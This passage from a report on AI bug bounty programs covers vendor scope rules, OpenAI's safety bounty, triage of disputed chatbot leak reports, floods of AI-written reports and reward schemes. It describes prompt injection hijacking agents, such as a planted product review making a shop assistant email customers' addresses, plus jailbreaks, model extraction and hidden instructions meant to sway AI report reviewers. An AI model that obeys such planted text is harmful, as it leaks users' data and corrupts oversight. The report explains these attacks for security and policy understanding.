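- **Proactive (46 companies).** These tell researchers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain their rules with definitions, examples or separate severity grades. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to an existing list and explain little. The other eight, OpenAI among them at the time, sent AI reports to a side channel that paid nothing.
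- **Silent (115 companies).** Their rules do not mention AI. Of these, 49 use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, whose report form lets a researcher choose an AI category, though she cannot tell whether the company will accept the report.
- **Restrictive (103 companies).** This group consists of the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright. The travel site Tripadvisor wrote the earliest AI rule in the study, in December 2018, and it was a refusal.

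Vendors whose rules don't mention AI can still be fairly open in practice. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has no mention of AI in its rules, but it has fixed a flaw that let planted text make the assistant run any code an attacker chose. Vendors in the proactive group can also be strict. Google, for example, excludes jailbreaks.

Of the policies that mention AI, 67% included some form of legal safe harbor for researchers, compared with 18% of those that do not. These figures imply that roughly one in five of all 264 companies offers it. Companies with fuller rules tend to include both, so mentioning AI probably does not cause a company to protect researchers. Policies that mention AI were also about twice as likely to give a time for answering reports (65% against 31%).

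The study covers only what companies wrote, not how their staff handled reports, and Cursor shows that the two can differ. Piao and colleagues could not see the terms of invitation-only programs or the companies' internal testing. They may also have missed some contact addresses, although a researcher looking for one would probably have missed them too. The sample leans toward companies large enough for Gartner to list. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53 with rules about AI, but the study counts only 48 that mention it. The policies date from August 2025 at the latest, and several of the largest companies have changed theirs since.

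### How Google, Microsoft and Anthropic widened their rules

Most of the rules about AI are recent. Piao and colleagues found seven companies that changed their rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025.

*Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023), published on October 26, 2023, announced that Google was reconsidering how to categorize bugs because generative AI raised concerns that traditional security did not, such as unfair bias and made-up answers. With the announcement, Google (2023) published a table of attacks, most of them grouped by what the attacker achieves.

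Google accepted reports of a prompt injection if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or property. It accepted attacks that stole a confidential model's exact architecture or weights, the numbers that make the model work, but not attacks that produced a partial or approximate copy. It accepted attacks that got a model to repeat its training data only if the data was sensitive and not public. It accepted inputs that cause a model to make a mistake if an attacker could use them reliably against a security control, for example to get a harmful file past a filter.

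Jailbreaks in the user's own session were out of scope, as was anything harmful that a person could already do with other tools, such as asking a chatbot a dangerous question whose answer is online.

In the first year of its AI bug bounty, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products. About one in six led to a product change, a rate similar to that of its other bounties. Google wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that researchers kept asking it to expand the program, above all for jailbreaks. It made no promises, but said it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and find ways to assess them.

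In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced that Google was giving AI its own reward program, separate from the abuse program that had covered it since 2023. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* presents the change as a way to give researchers clearer rules on scope and rewards, and adds that the Chrome program now also covers the browser's AI features. The AI program accepts reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, steal a model's parameters, or make lasting changes to a victim's AI settings.

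Google's new AI bug bounty program still excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections and alignment issues among the exclusions too, and quotes Google's view that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". The exclusion of prompt injections is probably narrower than it sounds, because planting text is a common way to change or leak someone's data, and the program pays for reports of both. A researcher who shows only that Gemini, Google's assistant, obeyed a planted sentence would presumably get nothing, while one who shows that the sentence made Gemini delete a stranger's files would have a valid report.

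Microsoft's rules resemble Google's. The two companies define one kind of attack, an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", in almost the same words, so at least one of them seems to have borrowed its wording. As of August 2025, Microsoft published a separate table for grading the severity of AI flaws. It had also changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the Edinburgh study, mostly to adjust how it judges reports and how much it pays for them. Microsoft later extended its bounty to all its products and to other companies' code, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

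Anthropic went furthest in accepting reports about model behavior. By August 2025 it was telling researchers that it actively sought reports on safety concerns in Claude, and it had extended its bounty work to the safeguards that jailbreaks bypass. That work has separate rules from the public bounty, which doesn't accept jailbreaks.

Companies can also narrow the scope of their bounties. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped taking reports of product flaws through the bounty for its open-source software because automated submissions, most of them invalid, had overwhelmed its reviewers. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google promised an update in early 2027 and is sending researchers to its other programs in the meantime.

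### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a second public program on Bugcrowd, alongside the one from 2023. OpenAI (2026) said the new program is for reports of flaws that pose real risks of abuse but are not security vulnerabilities. The same staff sort the reports for both programs and can move a report from one to the other.

Much of the new scope concerns AI agents, which act for a user by browsing, clicking or sending messages. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists OpenAI's Atlas browser and its coding tool Codex among the covered products. Researchers can report text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak data or cause harm. They can also report an agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own site at scale, or other harmful actions by an agent if they can show that the harm is plausible and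 material.

The program also accepts reports of ways to evade OpenAI's account bans and its controls against automated use, as long as the researcher follows the program's rules. Midjourney, by contrast, closed Reid Southen's new accounts.

Another category covers answers in which a model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning. A researcher who tricks a model into exposing OpenAI's proprietary information therefore has a valid report, but using much the same trick to get instructions for a crime generally doesn't qualify, because jailbreaks are out of scope. This fits the Edinburgh counts, in which vendors accepted model extraction nine times out of ten. Piao and colleagues suspect that vendors do so because it threatens their own intellectual property.

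OpenAI may still accept jailbreaks in two cases. It invites researchers to apply for private campaigns on particular harms, such as a model helping with biological weapons. It also considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case, and may reward one that leads directly to user harm if the researcher can point to "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

Few jailbreaks will meet the last condition, since OpenAI's other program excludes them on the ground that nobody can fix them directly. The program's rules apply a similar test to every report. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it wants to reward bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". On that reading, a report that a model is slightly too easy to persuade is a request for a product improvement.

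### Why a hijacked agent must misbehave half the time

For hijacked agents, OpenAI added a rule about evidence. The planted text must produce the harmful behavior at least 50% of the time.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain why it chose half, but one reason may be that less reliable attacks are harder to confirm. An employee who tries an attack five times has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of seeing it succeed at least once if it works half the time. If it works one time in 20, the chance is about 23% (1 − 0.95^5), and she would need 59 tries to raise it to 95%. Google's staff said in 2024 that when they could not reproduce a report, they could not tell whether they were making a mistake, the researcher had made one, or the flaw appears only "about once every hundred times".

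An attack that falls well short of OpenAI's rule can still be useful to an attacker. In the photo shop example, an attacker has hidden a message in a product review. If the assistant obeys it for one customer in 20 and emails that customer's address to the attacker, he would get about five addresses for every 100 customers who ask for a summary of the reviews.

Each customer has a 0.95 chance of escaping. If the tries are independent, the chance that all 100 escape is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the attack succeeds at least once with a probability of about 99.4%. On average, the attacker collects five addresses from a review he wrote only once. With 14 customers, he would have a better than even chance of getting at least one address.

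Independence is a strong assumption, though. If success depends on something all the customers share, such as which version of the model the shop is running that day, the attack may work on all of them or none. In the extreme case, the chance of at least one success drops back to 5%, but a successful attacker would get all 100 addresses. Real attacks probably fall somewhere in between, and the average number of victims is five either way.

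The threshold sorts reports by how easily OpenAI's staff can confirm them, which can differ greatly from how much damage the flaws could do. A company that runs its own models could use a script to repeat a short attack 59 times at little cost. Repeating a long task in which an agent browses several websites would take more time and money, so OpenAI has a better excuse for the threshold in those cases. It could still ask researchers for a success rate over a stated number of tries and weigh that against the potential harm.

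The announcement also doesn't specify how many tries count. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten tries. A researcher could therefore pass or fail by luck, or repeat the run until she passed.

### Whether AI flaws need rules of their own

People who think that only the harm matters would write a short scope that lists the company's AI products alongside its others and accepts any report of a serious enough result. Most vendors do something like this, if only by default, since 82% of the companies in the Edinburgh study have no rules specific to AI.

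General rules that don't mention AI often work well enough. Cursor fixed its flaw under such rules, and vendors whose rules do cover AI accept flaws defined by their result far more often than jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues add that people's expectations of AI may be what is new about it. People don't expect a spell-checker to refuse to correct abusive letters, for example.

The comparison with a spell-checker is limited because a chatbot may supply something its user could not have produced alone, whereas a spell-checker corrects a letter the user has already written. Google's policy handles this difference quite well. It excludes harms that are already possible with other tools, such as a chatbot repeating a web page, and leaves open cases in which the chatbot adds something.

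Vendors do not consistently judge flaws by the harm they cause. They judge data leaks by their results, but many of their reasons for excluding jailbreaks concern the mechanism. If only harm mattered, a jailbreak that produces working instructions for a weapon would rank near the top of any list, but the main public bounties of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all exclude it.

Google gave three such reasons in 2024. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to judge. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. Finally, any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be impossible.

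In the Edinburgh sample, vendors' most common reason for excluding AI flaws was a lack of demonstrated impact, cited by eight. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said they could not reproduce such flaws, and four accepted the risk as low. Two, including OpenAI, argued that nobody can patch these problems directly.

That last argument is weaker than it seems, because prompt injection has no certain fix either, yet ten of the 14 vendors that mention it accept reports of it, as OpenAI now does above its 50% threshold. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that ordinary code can contain the damage, whereas the damage from a jailbreak is the harmful text itself.

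Still, a company can find it worthwhile to pay for reports of a weakness it cannot remove, as OpenAI does in its invitation-only program for universal jailbreaks. Google's point about the number of jailbreaks is stronger. Universal jailbreaks are rare enough that a company can pay for each one, but it might never stop paying if it also rewarded every ordinary one.

Some vendors also describe the risk as part of the product. Piao and colleagues took their paper's title from a phrase in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, where Google defines an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a button that emails a photo to a friend also lets a spammer email thousands of strangers. Google does not want to remove such features, so it looks for protections that stop people from exploiting them at scale.

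Piao and colleagues cite the phrase as a reason vendors give for refusing reports about harmful content. Google uses it in its rules to introduce a program that accepts abuse risks in all the services its main bounty covers. If a risk is inherent in a feature, the company needs a different remedy, but Google's program is evidence that it can still accept the report.

The Edinburgh researchers also put it more harshly: AI vendors are selling products that the vendors themselves admit nobody can fix, at least not directly. They point out that this is not unique to AI. Earlier research had concluded that ordinary computers are too complex to secure completely, and the software industry sold them anyway, along with filters and other add-ons to compensate. On this point the history supports those who think AI is not special, but it doesn't make the products any safer for customers.

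The present rules leave out harm to people who are not the vendor's customers, and harm from what a model writes rather than from what it leaks. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies on news reports and public submissions, so it overrepresents problems that attract attention and misses flaws that companies fix quietly.

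Many of these incidents would also make poor bounty reports, since a single false answer gives a programmer nothing to fix. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least collect such reports through a separate channel, watch for trends and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm, but they do not argue that vendors should pay for the reports.

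## How reports are checked

A report within a program's scope still has to go through triage, which vendors developed for bugs that can be reproduced. A chatbot, however, can invent text that looks like another customer's data. People can also use chatbots to write convincing reports about bugs that don't exist, and vendors have received large numbers of these since 2025.

### From the inbox to the engineers

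If a platform runs the program, its staff discard spam and anything out of scope, then pass on the rest. HackerOne assigns each report to an analyst based on the analyst's skills, the report's likely severity and the researcher's record, as Lee (2026) explains in *Navigating the AI Wave*. With an AI product, the analyst also has to decide whether strange output is a security flaw, a safety problem or neither. Google directs complaints about content to the product's feedback button because, as Kotsovinos and Flynn explain, the button records the user's context and the model's version. Bounty reports usually lack those details.

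Next, a reviewer tries to reproduce the flaw. Elastic, which makes search software, installs a fresh copy of its product on a temporary machine, follows the researcher's steps and destroys the machine within 30 minutes, according to its *Agents vs. agents* (2026). A platform's reviewer cannot recreate ChatGPT as it was when something went wrong, with the same customers using it. The model's responses also vary by chance, which makes reproduction harder. OpenAI requires an attack on an agent to work half the time, which excludes some of the flaws that are hardest to reproduce.

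The reviewer also looks for duplicates, since programs normally pay only the first person to report a bug. Reports that point to the same line of code are easy to match. Chatbot reports are harder, because one fault can produce completely different strange text for two users, and separate faults can produce similar text. If a reviewer wrongly closes one report, later reports of the same problem may be closed as its duplicates.

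Elastic grades a flaw's severity by asking who the realistic attacker is, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the flaw exists only in an unusual setup. These questions work well for most software but poorly when a chatbot accidentally shows someone a stranger's file. The stranger has lost privacy even though there is no attacker and the person who saw the file may be unable to make it happen again.

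Finally, engineers have to fix the flaw. HackerOne's chief executive writes in TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings* that a confirmed flaw must reach the right team and compete with that team's other work, and that the fix must then pass a new test. Over the past year, security teams on the platform cut the time they take to fix a critical flaw by about half, but their backlog of critical flaws grew nearly 29-fold. For a chatbot, the right team could be the one that trains the model, writes its filters or runs the servers. If the flaw appeared only once, a clean result on the new test is little evidence that it was fixed.

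Checking a report can take less than a day when everything goes well. In May 2020, researchers from the German firm Code White reported a flaw in a firewall made by the security company Sophos. Sophos confirmed receipt in just over an hour, reproduced the flaw about 13.5 hours after the report arrived and sent customers a first fix the same day, according to the timeline in its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*.

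### The leak that OpenAI's model made up

In May 2025 a researcher known as requilence was transcribing long recordings with one of OpenAI's speech-to-text models. When a recording ran close to the 1,500-second limit, the model sometimes returned unrelated text instead of a transcript. The text came in several languages and read like answers to other people's questions.

Requilence concluded that the model was leaking other customers' chats, and on May 29 sent an encrypted report to OpenAI's disclosure address. Reporting through Bugcrowd would have meant agreeing not to discuss the finding (requilence, 2025). OpenAI sent an automatic reply, but no person answered, even after a second email on June 10. On July 15, 47 days after the first report, requilence published a warning without technical details. OpenAI's security team got in touch the next morning.

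The most convincing evidence was a detailed financial report on a little-known company in Kazakhstan. Requilence had asked ChatGPT for the same report with web search turned off, and it replied that it had no such figures. The original text therefore seemed to come from a real customer who had web search turned on. The test was sensible, but it only showed how a model responds to a question about the company, not what it writes when nobody has asked it anything.

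OpenAI explained that its service had cut the overlong audio down to nothing, so the model received an empty input. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. With no input, the model picks its first token at random and continues from there, which can produce a fluent document unrelated to anything a user asked. On a second look, requilence saw that most of the company's figures were round numbers, such as 17,000,000, and did not match public filings.

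Requilence apologized for the mistake. Nobody outside OpenAI could see the empty input, but the made-up figures support the company's explanation. The service did have a bug, because it should have returned an error message, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time it replied. A short answer in June would probably have prevented the false alarm. Requilence had waited slightly longer than the 45 days that CERT/CC allows by default.

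### The report that OpenAI reopened

Adam Uzonyi, an independent security researcher who runs a programming school, writes that he was using ChatGPT normally in 2026 when it gave him detailed information he had never entered, including what looked like a stranger's medical records.

Uzonyi reported this through Bugcrowd. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible", said it contained too little information to repeat the finding, and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi sent another report insisting that the data was real, and staff marked it as a duplicate. After he sent a third, with "URGENT" in the title, staff reopened the first report. They told him a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI graded the flaw P1, paid him $2,000 and marked it as resolved.

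*Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) says in its abstract that OpenAI confirmed the text Uzonyi saw was authentic data from another user, but later says that OpenAI did not confirm this. OpenAI acknowledged that he had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to his conversation, and said it had reviewed the report and addressed the underlying issue. It did not confirm that the information belonged to a real user or included personal or medical data. It also did not explain the cause, and it limited what he could publish.

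The P1 grade suggests that OpenAI found something serious, but it doesn't show that the medical records were real. A fault that could expose customers' files might deserve the top grade even if these records were invented.

Uzonyi offers two possible causes. AI companies save computing power by storing work done on one request and reusing it for others, and a mix-up there could put one customer's text into another's conversation. Or the software that searches uploaded files may have failed to check who owned them, like the photo shop's order page. He did not run tests to decide between the two.

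### What only the company can check

Requilence's and Uzonyi's evidence was fluent, specific text that they had not supplied. A reviewer who cannot reproduce such a report learns very little about whether the text was leaked or made up, because a model that starts from a random token writes something different each time, and a leak that depends on two customers' requests colliding at the same instant may never happen again.

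An outsider can compare the text with public records, as requilence eventually did. Wrong figures suggest that the model made the text up, but correct ones don't prove a leak, because the model may have learned them in training. Private data such as a diagnosis usually isn't in public records, so the researcher would have to find the patient and ask, using information they should never have seen.

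The company can check the report without reproducing the fault. If it has kept its logs, it can look up the request and see exactly what the model received. If the input was empty, the model invented the text, but if it contained part of someone else's file, the text was a leak. Staff can also search stored files and chats for matching passages.

Some leaks are easier to recognize because the exposed data, such as billing details, comes from stored records, so a model can't have made it up. For example, ChatGPT's leak in March 2023 may have let some users see other people's names, email addresses and payment addresses, according to IAPP's *OpenAI bug exposed ChatGPT user data* (2023).

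Uzonyi proposes that a reviewer with access to the logs should see any report of exposed personal data before anyone closes it as not reproducible. He adds that specific, consistent details should prompt a check. The Kazakh company's financial report also had such details, so they are weak evidence of a leak. It is still reasonable to check the logs when a report has them, because the logs can settle whether data leaked.

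The proposal would, however, have reviewers reading customers' private conversations, and a company has good reason to let as few people as possible do that. Many users also mistake things a model made up for real secrets, as the warnings in OpenAI's bounty rules suggest, so the reviewers could have many false alarms to check.

### Why curl stopped paying

Reviewers also have less time for each report than they used to. The triage queue at Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's programs, grew by 334% in three weeks in March 2026, almost entirely because of poor reports. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* (2026) explains that AI has made convincing reports easy to write, but checking them takes as much work as before.

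The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its small security team had to deal with the same kind of reports, although curl is not an AI product. From April 2019 curl paid researchers between $500 and $10,000 per flaw, depending on severity. The bounty program uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000.

In May 2025 the curl project received a report of an attack using HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool, but the function it described did not exist in curl and the output was fake. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described the report and admitted that he had wasted far too much time on it.

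Before 2025, more than 15% of the reports to curl described real vulnerabilities. In 2025, fewer than 5% did. According to a 2025 post by Stenberg that CoClaw (2026) summarizes, three or four team members typically spent between 30 minutes and three hours each on a report. That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. At a 5% rate, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability, compared with about 10 to 80 hours at 15%.

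Stenberg tried asking people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He tried banning offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public ridicule helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

Stenberg suspected that the money attracted the bad reports, but a comparison he published gives some reason for doubt. HackerOne's figures showed that other open-source programs that paid bounties, including those of Ruby, Node and Rails, had flat or slightly falling numbers over the same year.

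Curl then moved its reporting to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found it unsuitable and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. By spring, Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure*, reports were arriving at more than one a day, about double the rate of 2025. But they were much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another of his posts, puts the share of real vulnerabilities back at 15% to 16%. Stronger AI models came out in February, at almost the same time as the payments ended, so it is hard to know which change improved the reports, but ending the payments clearly didn't reduce the work.

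Good reports were exhausting too, because each one needs a fix and a public notice. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its team could rest. Since October 26 it has asked people to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg acknowledges that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit the flaws before users have the fix.

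### Google's pause and the share of real reports

In March 2026 Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). In October it went further and paused its open-source bounty for new reports of product flaws, blaming invalid automated submissions. The pause does not affect reports about the open-source supply chain, meaning attempts to tamper with the software on its way to users. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, pointed out that the company had spent much of the year praising AI for finding bugs.

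HackerOne also paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). Intel suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, though it has not confirmed that AI was the reason.

The table shows how the number of reports and the share that were real changed. Each organization counts real reports differently, so the rows are not directly comparable.

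| Program | Number of reports | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|
| curl | Doubled in 2025; by spring 2026, four to five times the 2024 rate | Over 15% before 2025, under 5% in 2025, 15–16% in spring 2026 |
| HackerOne, all clients | Up 76% in a year by March 2026; up 130% in a year by the third quarter | About 25% confirmed exploitable as of April 2026, and steady |
| Elastic | Over 1,390 in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together | AI review rejects about 70% before any attempt at reproduction |
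| Sophos | 7,091 since December 2017 | 19% earned a payment |

Most bug reports were invalid long before chatbots. About one in five was valid in Bugcrowd's early figures, and the rate at Sophos is similar. The fall in curl's share of valid reports in 2025 therefore seems to have been unusually severe, and the larger problem elsewhere is the number of reports.

Even if the share of reports that are real holds steady, reviewers have more work when the number of reports grows. HackerOne (2026) reported growth of 76% in a year, with 25% of reports real in both years. For every 100 reports a year earlier, there are now 176, so real findings rose from 25 to 44 and false ones from 75 to 132. That is 19 more real findings, but also 57 more false reports for reviewers to rule out. The rates come from a press release, and HackerOne earns money from sorting reports, but the pattern fits curl's experience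 in 2026.

Valid reports about AI products are also increasing. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that the number of programs covering AI products had doubled in two years and that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen 222%. If both figures cover the same period, the average program now receives about 60% more valid AI vulnerability reports.

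### Asking for proof and identification

The most common response has been to ask for more evidence. GitHub now requires a working demonstration that an attacker could exploit the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Google's Chrome program asks for short reports built around a reproducer, which is code or a set of steps that triggers the bug. OpenAI now pays bonuses for high-quality reports and says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers develop a fix, Help Net Security reported in November 2026.

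These rules work well against invented bugs in ordinary software, because code either triggers the bug or it doesn't, but they work badly for someone in Uzonyi's position, who had seen one piece of text that he could neither repeat nor verify. Sophos also notes that programs have traditionally told researchers to stop at the first sign of a flaw so that they don't touch customers' data, and that demanding fuller proof pushes them to go further. It suggests giving trusted researchers a controlled way to demonstrate the damage, which would not help a newcomer.

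Platforms have stopped trying to distinguish human from machine writing. HackerOne's code of conduct makes researchers responsible for a report whether they or a tool wrote the first draft. Stenberg now asks for a short opening paragraph written by a person, reasoning that someone who can't explain a flaw in a few sentences doesn't understand it.

HackerOne and Bugcrowd also check researchers' identities before they can report to paid programs. Bugcrowd limits how often accounts with poor records can submit, and bans those that send ten or more invalid reports. According to Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, the team behind Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, requires researchers to destroy one unit of the currency for each report they want considered for a reward, even if the report turns out to be a duplicate. Stenberg has so far rejected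 submission fees, partly because they would deter some people who find real flaws.

### AI reviewers

Several companies now also use AI to sort the reports. Elastic's engineers used to spend 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, and its AI now does a first review for about $2. The AI identifies what the researcher claims, whether the behavior is a flaw or an intended feature, and how severe it would be. Another AI review then challenges the result. On 764 reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with Elastic's staff 85% of the time.

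A person at Elastic makes the final decision on every report. HackerOne lets its software close clear cases itself, such as spam and duplicates, which make up close to half of all reports. Lee writes that HackerOne allowed this only after the software proved more accurate than the company's baseline. In October HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, handles 70% of its reports with no person involved and wants to reach 85% by the end of 2026.

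These accuracy figures mostly measure agreement with human reviewers. If reviewers tend to close reports that look like a model's invention, software tuned to match them will close those reports too and still score well. HackerOne sends a report back to a person if the researcher comments on an automatic closure. This is useful, but a person without access to the vendor's logs could not have resolved Uzonyi's case either.

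A researcher can also attack the software by hiding an instruction in a report that tells the AI to raise the severity grade or approve a payment. This is prompt injection, the same kind of attack that AI companies pay people to find. To guard against it, Elastic gives its AI no access to important passwords and no way to reply to the researcher.

### Time lost on both sides

Vendors complain mainly about wasted time. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce a vivid but entirely fabricated report. Stenberg told Computer Weekly that when he asks some reporters a question, they paste it into an AI and send back the answer. Accurate reports can also waste time if several people send the same one. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people keep finding the same bugs with the same tools. Some senders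 may not be looking for bounties. Bugcrowd traced a number of offending accounts to security firms that appeared to be using its reviewers' verdicts to train their own AI systems.

Researchers complain about getting no reply and about reviewers who reject real findings. A wrong rejection can also hurt a researcher's standing on HackerOne, where closing a report as "not applicable" lowers the reporter's reputation score. Stenberg notes in *curl bug-bounty stats* that reporters sometimes argue for the label "informative" instead because it doesn't lower their score. Platforms now use reporters' records to decide whose reports to read first, so a reviewer's mistake hurts newcomers more.

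Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security firm Assetnote, says companies now take far longer to review real reports and act on them. He can't see himself continuing to send original research to some programs he has contributed to for a decade, because they don't distinguish him from someone with no credibility. Help Net Security expects that some researchers like him may keep their findings private or limit themselves to invitation-only bounty programs.

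## What researchers are paid

After a company confirms a flaw, it decides how much to pay for the report. Most bounty programs publish ranges, so a researcher can estimate her payment, but she learns the exact amount only after she has given the company all her findings.

### How a company prices a flaw

Payment depends mostly on a flaw's severity grade, because each grade has its own pay range. Bugcrowd suggests a standard grade for common types of flaw, and the client company can change it. OpenAI alone decides how serious a flaw is, whatever grade it had before, but promises a full explanation if it lowers the grade, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities*.

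The reward also depends on the asset, meaning the product or server where the flaw sits. The photo shop would pay well for the order-page bug in its live store and much less for the same bug on a forgotten test site full of invented customers. OpenAI's first program had separate reward tiers for ChatGPT, the API (the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models) and several other groups of targets. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* explained that flaws in some of these groups could not earn the advertised maximum.

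Some companies now also base payment on the quality of the report, so a script that triggers the bug every time can earn more than a one-paragraph description.

### OpenAI's rewards from 2023 to early 2026

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it offered $200 for a minor flaw and up to $20,000 for an exceptional one. The researchers who had found the ChatGPT account takeover flaws a few weeks earlier received nothing. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reports that the first 14 rewards averaged $1,287.50. Most were between $200 and $300, and a single award of $6,500 made up more than a third of the total of about $18,000.

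In March 2025 OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". The usual rewards for less remarkable flaws did not change. One common group of flaws lets a user open other people's records by changing an identifier. OpenAI usually paid $200 to $6,500 for these, even at the three most serious grades, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*. It doubled that range to $400–$13,000, but only until April 30, 2025.

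By then the program had rewarded 209 reports, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). A year later, the technology news site DIGIT reported a total of 417 and an average reward of $590.95 over the latest three months. If that average held all year, OpenAI paid about $123,000 for the year's 208 valid reports. A few large awards in other months would change this rough estimate a lot.

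OpenAI almost certainly paid nobody its top prize of $100,000 in the three months when its average award was $590.95. One such award would have pushed the average higher unless OpenAI had rewarded about 170 reports in those months, and it rewarded only 208 in the entire year.

### The scheme of November 2026

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced new bug bounty rewards. Headlines featured a top payout of $172,000, but the base award for an exceptional critical flaw is still at most $100,000. The larger change was to the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, whose midpoints more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, Codex or the API can now earn a base award of up to $30,000.

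Bonuses account for the rest. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. There is also a loyalty bonus with five tiers, the highest of which is 31337, an old hacker spelling of "elite". OpenAI's top example comes to $171,925, from which the top loyalty multiplier follows:

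$171,925 ÷ ($100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15) = 1.15

The bonuses compound, so the total is $100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925. If OpenAI added them together instead, the total would be $160,000.

OpenAI's other example is an attack that takes over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reported that the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is $30,000 multiplied by the same three bonuses. OpenAI presented both sums as illustrations, not as awards it has paid.

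The loyalty bonus slightly favors people who already have a record with OpenAI. If a newcomer gets no loyalty bonus, she would receive $44,850 for the same one-click attack, about $6,700 less than a researcher in the top tier. The severity grade that staff choose affects her payment far more.

Researchers who pursue the quality bonus also risk having someone else report the flaw first. A researcher who spends a few more days building a reliable demonstration to earn the extra 15% gains on average only if the chance that someone else reports the bug in the meantime is below about 13% (1 − 1/1.15). That chance may often be higher, because many people run the same AI tools on the same products. A company that wants careful reports could let people register a finding early and add the demonstration later without losing their place.

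The new ranges apply only to the program for security flaws. OpenAI's separate safety program pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, and its first two rewards averaged $500. A report of a hijacked agent leaking a customer's data could plausibly fit either program, so the program OpenAI's staff choose may matter more to the researcher than any bonus. In 2026, OpenAI raised its prize for a universal jailbreak on biological topics from $25,000 to $50,000, more than the base award for most critical security flaws.

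Most of the increases came after two findings that had earned much less.

### Hacktron and the help forum

In July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security firm Hacktron got into an internal code repository at OpenAI through its public help forum. They described this in *Hacking OpenAI*, published under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026).

The forum ran on Discourse, a popular program for discussion sites, and the company that makes Discourse hosted it. Two flaws made the intrusion possible. The first was that Discourse used an outdated version of libheif, a library that reads image files, with a known memory error that had already been fixed elsewhere. The second was a mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and the access tokens the forum received also worked for ChatGPT.

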